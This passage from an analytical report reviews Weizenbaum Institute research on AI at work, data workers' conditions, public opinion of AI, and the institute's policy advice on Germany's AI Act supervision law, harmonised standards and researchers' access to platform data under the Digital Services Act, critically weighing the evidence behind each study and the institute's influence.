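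Butollo and colleagues conclude that human expertise is not losing importance and that the debate about AI is helping professions to see what their core is. The interviews show that people in these professions believe this, but they are weaker evidence that it is true. The interviewees were judging their own occupations, and a coaching association is unlikely to say that software could replace coaches. The researchers did not measure whether the work got better or worse. The interviews also predate AI agents that carry out whole programming tasks on their own, so the programmers' description of AI as a support tool applies to the tools of 2023.

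The worry about juniors deserves more weight, although experiments that Butollo and colleagues cite seem to conflict with it. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 40% and improved the quality by 18%, and the weaker writers gained most. A study of customer support also found that novices benefited far more than experienced staff. These results are compatible with the worry, because a beginner with an AI assistant may do better work now but learn less for later, and an experiment with single tasks would only measure the first effect. The Potsdam factory experiment fits this explanation, since the people who had to learn the whole process did worse at first and better later.

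The survey showed only minor differences between the three professions, while the interviews revealed large ones. One likely reason is that survey participants rated fixed statements on a five-point scale. Programmers often use "creativity" to mean a clever choice of tools, while scientists use it to mean a new question, so both can tick "agree" with different things in mind. The survey also included only people who already used ChatGPT, which excluded many likely sceptics. This may be why the coaches surveyed said that ChatGPT helped them find creative solutions, while those interviewed doubted that its ideas had much depth.

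Larger projects are under way. In *The Symbiosis of Generative AI and Work*, Butollo, Gerber and colleagues describe a project funded by the federal labour ministry that covers five fields, including marketing, human resources and programming. The programme of the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Conference 2026* (2026) lists a talk on generative AI at work by four members of that team. In December 2025, Anne Krüger and Ingmar Mundt presented the first results of a separate three-year project on AI in science.

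### Data workers investigate their own workplaces

AI systems also depend on data workers, people paid to label training material, check outputs or moderate content. Many work for outsourcing companies or through online platforms, often under agreements that forbid them to talk about the job. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, data workers study their own workplaces. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the institute, leads the project with outside partners such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. The project is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880 so that French workers could describe their own conditions.

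The project works with selected data workers rather than a random sample, pays them for their research and lets them publish anonymously if they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. The participants decide what to investigate and how to present it, and have produced essays, films, podcasts and comics. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who worked as a content moderator in Nairobi, reported on mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators. People who do small tasks for online platforms have described low and unpredictable pay.

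Miceli and her colleagues argue that data workers are authorities on their own work and should help decide what researchers ask. A worker knows how long a task takes compared with the time the company pays for, and what the written instructions leave out, which an outside researcher may not know to ask about. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study by researchers outside the institute, takes a similar approach. The researchers worked with the African Content Moderators Union, treated its members as co-producers of scientific knowledge, and wanted to give the union information it could use to push for better conditions.

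Critics can object that testimony from selected people cannot show how common a condition is. If 15 moderators describe trauma, the share among all moderators could be 10% or 80%. People with bad experiences have more reason to take part, and organisers who want to improve conditions have more reason to look for them. Workers who find the job tolerable, or who are too afraid to speak, may never come forward.

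Workers' accounts are useful even if they don't show how common a problem is. One contract is enough to prove that a company used a certain clause, and a detailed account can explain how the work causes harm, for instance when a daily quota leaves no time to recover from a violent video. A random sample would be better for measuring how many people this affects, but nobody has a complete list of data workers to draw one from, and the companies that could provide parts of it have little reason to. Later researchers can also use careful accounts to decide which questions to put in a survey.

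This is a good answer as long as the claims don't go beyond what the accounts can support. The accounts can establish that certain practices exist, especially where contracts, payslips or several independent witnesses confirm them, but not that most data workers experience them.

Academics also hire people through data-work platforms, and in 2025 a team of researchers and data workers, including Miceli, published ethical principles for doing so. The institute's own researchers use paid online platforms for surveys such as the one on knowledge work.

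### What the general population thinks of AI

The Weizenbaum Panel has surveyed people in Germany every year since 2019, mainly about political attitudes and participation in a digital society. For the sixth round, in 2024, the researchers questioned 2,658 people, more than in any earlier round. They added a sample of younger respondents because the people in a long-running panel grow older.

The Weizenbaum Institute reports that respondents rated AI slightly more positively in 2024 than in previous years. In a simple random sample of this size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, and the Panel's more complicated sample probably makes the real margin somewhat larger. A slight change between two rounds could therefore be partly due to chance, and a trend over several years would be more convincing. The institute has published the data from 2019 to 2024,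 so other researchers can check for one.

Of these studies, only the Panel can support statements about the whole population. But it records general opinions of AI, which are very different from experiences of it at work. A retired teacher and a warehouse worker whose shifts are planned by an algorithm may give AI the same rating for unrelated reasons.

### Why the accounts may disagree

Nobody can yet compare in numbers what managers, works councils and data workers report, because the company survey has no published results and the Data Workers' Inquiry does not produce percentages. Their situations also differ. Managers and works councils in Germany deal with AI that a company buys and introduces, and the councils have legal rights in the process. A moderator at an outsourcing company in Nairobi helps to make or run AI that somebody else sells, usually without comparable rights. If works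 councils report manageable conflicts while data workers report serious harm, both could be accurate. In Krzywdzinski's review, the power of employees was one of the factors that shaped the outcomes of automation, which is a reason to expect such a gap.

Other disagreements come from how researchers count. When Krzywdzinski sorted the 77 studies, he recorded an increase in skill requirements if they rose for most employees, even if a small group lost skills. Someone who interviewed only that small group would report the opposite result from the same factory. Krzywdzinski describes his approach as a considerable simplification, though a review of that size could hardly do without one.

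## Legal analysis, criticism of AI and advice to lawmakers

Researchers at the institute also comment on laws while governments are still writing them. Three policy papers from autumn 2025 cover AI supervision in Germany, checks on high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, and researchers' access to data from online platforms. Germany has since passed its law on AI supervision, so readers can compare it with what the institute asked for.

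### Who supervises AI in Germany

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to choose the authorities that enforce it. Each needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline. In September the federal digital ministry drew up a draft law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (BMDS, 2025). The draft gave most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways.

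In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) commented on the German draft law implementing the AI Act. They welcomed the choice of an existing independent agency but saw a possible conflict with the constitution. German states run their own administrations and are usually in charge of the areas where most of the AI Act's high-risk uses fall, such as schools and residence permits. Under the draft, a federal agency would have supervised how a state's schools use AI, and Braun and colleagues wanted the government to drop this.

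Braun and colleagues also doubted the independence of a new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur that was to supervise the most sensitive uses of AI, in policing, border control, the courts and elections. EU law requires the supervisor of these uses to have its own budget and members qualified in data protection. The chamber would consist of the agency's president and two vice-presidents, and no German law requires them to have such qualifications. Braun and colleagues preferred the federal data protection commissioner, since the AI Act names data protection authorities as an option for this task.

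The ministry wanted to avoid conflicting interpretations by different authorities, and argued that data protection authorities have no experience in regulating products. Industry shared the first concern. The AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) welcomed a single contact point because it would help start-ups and small companies. The digital-business association BVDW complained in its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025) that even the draft split supervision among too many authorities. The concern about divided supervision is a serious objection to the institute's position, because both of the institute's main proposals would involve more authorities. The objection carries less weight for police software than for ordinary products, because a mistake in police software can deprive someone of their freedom.

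Under the draft, a company could test a high-risk system in real conditions if it heard nothing from the authority within 30 days. The AI Act allows such automatic approval but does not require it, and Braun and colleagues wanted explicit permission every time. They also wanted fines for public bodies, which the draft exempted. The AI Act requires member states to regulate "to what extent" authorities can be fined, and Braun and colleagues concluded that states may limit such fines but not abolish them. The EU's older data protection regulation supports this reading, because it lets states decide "whether and to what extent" to fine authorities, and the AI Act leaves out the "whether".

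The Bundestag passed the law in summer 2026, and it took effect on 29 July. The final text of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) meets one of the institute's main requests in full.

| What Braun and colleagues wanted | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| No federal supervision of state authorities | Yes. Each state decides who supervises its own public bodies |
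| Data protection commissioner in charge of the most sensitive uses | No. The chamber stays in the Bundesnetzagentur, with the same three members |
| No automatic approval of tests | No. Approval still follows after 30 days without a reply |
| Fines for public bodies | No. Public bodies remain exempt |
| Public register of AI systems | No. The only new register covers critical infrastructure and is closed to the public |
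| Binding schedule for consulting affected groups | Partly. The law requires regular involvement of civil society, unions and researchers, without a schedule |

The change on state authorities takes away much of the chamber's work, because most police forces and courts belong to the states. The question of independence now also arises for whichever authority each state chooses. For the remaining cases, the law bars the chamber from taking instructions and lets only the chamber direct its staff. But the chamber relies on the agency for staff and resources, so the objection about its budget still applies.

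Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can demand an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI. In Germany, a private company that relies on such AI to reject a job applicant and refuses to explain the decision risks a fine of up to €50,000, while a city administration that does the same is exempt.

The institute cannot claim sole credit for the change it did get. Hamburg made the same constitutional argument in its statement on the draft, and legal scholars whom Braun and colleagues cite had raised it before them. As a state government that would have had to accept federal supervision, Hamburg probably had more influence than a research institute. Other groups also made some of the requests that failed. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, written on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Sombetzki (2025) called for independent oversight and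 a mandatory register.

The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The institute can then argue for its proposals again.

### Technical standards and checks before sale

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical procedures. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's list of topics includes risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has adopted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Companies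 may choose other solutions but must justify them, so most will probably follow the standards.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. Who does the checking depends on the type of system:

- **AI in products such as medical devices:** usually an outside assessor, as existing product law requires.
- **Biometric systems:** the provider or an outside assessor, at the provider's choice, if harmonised standards are available.
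- **Other listed uses, such as education, hiring, public benefits and migration:** the provider itself.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore assess its own product and put it on the market without any outside check.

*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) criticises both mechanisms. A standard for hiring software might have to set how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men, which is partly a political decision. Berendt and colleagues say that large international companies dominate the committees that make such decisions. Interest groups at European level can comment but not vote, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the transparency of one of these committees and the range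 of experts on it.

Berendt and colleagues want the German government to press for mandatory outside audits of all high-risk systems. This would not require a new law, because Article 43 of the AI Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the uses that providers now check themselves. They also want audits to be repeated, since systems change after release. Hate speech filters are one of their examples, because users keep inventing new slurs. They want a central register of the audit results, trial audits that involve affected people, and public money so that civil society groups can help people complain and take part in writing standards.

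Berendt and colleagues' evidence that self-assessment fails consists mainly of two cases, and they overstate one of them. In Rotterdam, outsiders revealed that a system for detecting welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The other case is a US lawsuit against the software company Workday. Berendt and colleagues write that Workday's screening system was "conditionally certified" to have had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. But the court only gave conditional certification to an age discrimination claim, which lets applicants pursue it together. It did not find that the software discriminates. Relying on public cases also creates a selection problem, because harms that journalists uncover become public, while mistakes that a company finds and corrects before release usually do not.

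Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from mandatory audits. The paper names their employer but does not discuss this conflict of interest, which is relevant to readers but does not make the argument wrong.

The best argument for industry-led standards is that the companies building AI systems know the most about testing them, while many consumer groups and unions have no experience with technical standards, as Berendt and colleagues acknowledge. Self-assessment is also quicker and cheaper, especially for small companies. If every high-risk system needed an outside audit, many would have to wait for an assessor. The industry association Bitkom argues in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* that standards should draw on existing industry practice, follow international norms and cover only what the AI Act requires.

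Outside audits are most justified where the people affected cannot notice an error. A rejected applicant does not see how the software ranked everyone else, so complaints are unlikely to reveal a bias. The Commission could require audits for such uses first, rather than for all uses at once.

The standards are also late, and Bitkom asked for another 24 months before the high-risk rules apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bill that the German government sent to the Bundesrat (2026) still gave 2 August 2026 as the general starting date of the AI Act. The German law, published five days before that date, lists no amendment to the AI Act, but this does not rule out a postponement just before that date or later. A delay would leave more time to train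 assessors, which would weaken one argument against outside audits.

Germany could not change the EU's rules on conformity assessment in its own law. It gave the Bundesnetzagentur the task of contributing to standards committees but provides no seats or money for civil society on those committees.

### Automated decisions and training data

The institute's group on norm setting and decision processes studies the law on automated decisions. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies (2025) examined how the AI Act's rules on data relate to algorithmic bias and to model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on the output of other models.

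Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Model collapse can make such biases worse. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and miss rare ones, so a second model trained on its output has even fewer rare cases to learn from. If only 2% of the people in a medical dataset have a certain condition, they could largely disappear from the data after a few rounds of such training.

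Article 10 covers only part of this problem because it applies to high-risk systems, while much AI-generated text ends up in the training data of general-purpose language models, which are subject to different rules. The standard on dataset quality will determine how strictly "representative" is interpreted in practice, so the dispute over who writes the standards matters here too.

### One request for platform data

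Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They apply to the company for data that anyone can see, and to a public authority for other data, such as what the platform recommended to individual users. Researchers anywhere in the world can use either route if they study "systemic risks" in the EU, for example to elections or public health.

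Companies have had to provide researchers with public data since February 2024. In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) report that application forms contain between 8 questions (Snap) and 55 (Meta). Platforms have rejected some researchers for living outside the EU, although the law does not allow this. Others had long exchanges with platforms that kept asking them to narrow their projects, and some who received data found errors in it.

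In July 2025, the Commission set out the procedure for access to non-public data. A researcher in Berlin who wants to know how often TikTok recommended each party's videos before an election could request data on far more users than took part in the data donation project. Because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on the request.

| Step | Time limit | What can go wrong |
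|---|---|---|
| The researcher applies through an EU portal, describing the data, the risk studied, the funding and the security measures | None | The researcher does not know what data TikTok holds, or the university lacks secure systems |
| The German authority can check the application first, then the Irish regulator decides whether to send TikTok a formal request | 80 working days | The application is incomplete, or the Irish regulator has too many cases |
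| TikTok can ask for changes, and the regulator decides | 15 days each | TikTok says it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets |
| TikTok can ask for mediation, at its own expense | 65 working days | The regulator agrees to a narrower request |

If the regulator rejects TikTok's objections or the mediation fails, the latest version of the request stands. Seiling and colleagues say the process takes at most 175 working days, or nearly nine months. Their total is slightly too high because they count the 30 calendar days in the third step as working days. But there is no fixed upper limit, because the regulator can extend its 80 days if it has good reason. A company can also fail to comply, in which case the researcher depends on the Commission to enforce the law.

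The first step may be the hardest, because researchers have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but these can be incomplete. Seiling and colleagues therefore advise researchers to request data even if the catalogue does not list it.

Platforms have legitimate reasons for caution. A viewing history can reveal a person's politics, health or sexuality, and a leak would harm users who never agreed to take part in a study. The rules therefore allow the regulator to require researchers to work only on a secure system and take no data away. But such safeguards are expensive, and Seiling and colleagues warn that access could become something only rich institutions can afford.

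The institute may have influenced these rules. In December 2024, Klinger, Ohme and Seiling commented on the Commission's draft in *Response to the Consultation on the Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. The draft required a summary of the research project, and they feared that platforms could tamper with the data if they knew the purpose of a study. The final version requires less information and gives researchers more control over who sees it. The Commission did not address other criticisms.

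Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, describe Article 40 as giving independent researchers their first legal right to platform data in the public interest. However, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers with experience of the EU policy process, warns that significant barriers to getting the data remained in practice when the new procedure was adopted.

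### Rehak's criticism of AI

Rainer Rehak, who works on digitalisation and sustainability at the institute, argues that AI in its current form cannot be made sustainable. He points to its use of electricity, water and metals, the concentration of data in a few companies and the badly paid work of labelling that data. He also rejects the idea that AI can find neutral solutions to environmental problems. Software that optimises city traffic, for example, can prioritise faster car journeys, cleaner air or safer cycling, and he thinks people have to make that choice politically before any software can help.

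Rehak similarly argues that common descriptions of AI, such as saying that a system "decides" or is "objective", hide the people who chose its data and goals. This warning is useful when an authority blames a rejected application on the computer. It is less useful for judging what AI can do, because a system can be very capable even if people set its goals. Capabilities have also grown so quickly that some claims that were exaggerated in 2023 are now accurate.

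Improvements in efficiency do not refute the argument about sustainability. AI models need less and less computing power for a given task, yet data centres use more electricity each year because people use AI for more things. If a query takes a tenth of the electricity but people send twenty times as many, total consumption doubles. But the effect on the climate also depends on how the electricity is generated and on what the AI replaces or saves, so rising consumption does not prove that sustainable AI is impossible. To prove that, Rehak would have to show that the harms outweigh the benefits for nearly every use.

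Rehak's own colleagues appear to take a more moderate position in their work. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, his group proposes smaller AI systems that use only the resources they need, with the people affected having a say in design and operation. Rehak and five co-authors also developed a grid for assessing the social impact of AI in Earth observation, the analysis of data about the planet from satellites and other sensors. Such a grid is useful only if some uses of AI can turn out better than others. The criticism is a convincing case against building ever larger systems by default, but it goes further than the evidence as a claim about all current AI.

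### Evidence of influence

The institute has access to policymakers. Its researchers have given evidence to the AI commission of the North Rhine-Westphalia parliament, and it invites members of parliament to breakfast briefings. The institute says it ran a series of discussions on implementing the AI Act with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, from September 2024 to July 2025. In 2025 it published 17 policy papers, discussion papers and expert reports, and its researchers gave 385 talks to academic and other audiences. In September 2025 the federal family ministry appointed Annika Baumann, a researcher at the institute, to its expert commission on protecting children and young people online.

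None of this shows that the institute changed a law. The discussion series ended two months before the ministry finished its draft, so officials could have used what they heard there, but it may equally have had no effect. The best evidence comes from comparing drafts with final texts. Lawmakers moved in the direction the institute wanted on supervision by the states and on the summary of research projects. But other organisations also commented on both drafts, so these changes do not show whose argument persuaded the officials.

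The Wissenschaftsrat found in its 2024 evaluation that politicians value the institute's advice highly. It praised the institute's contacts in Berlin and its work for several state governments. These findings are evidence of a good reputation, but an effect on legislation is harder to establish. The Wissenschaftsrat recommended that the institute set targets for its advisory work too, and collect structured feedback to track its effects.

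The institute could do much of this with few resources. After each law passes, it could publish a table showing each request it made, the outcome and who else made the same request. It could also ask officials which submissions they used, preferably through an outside interviewer, because officials may be too polite to tell the institute that they did not use its paper.
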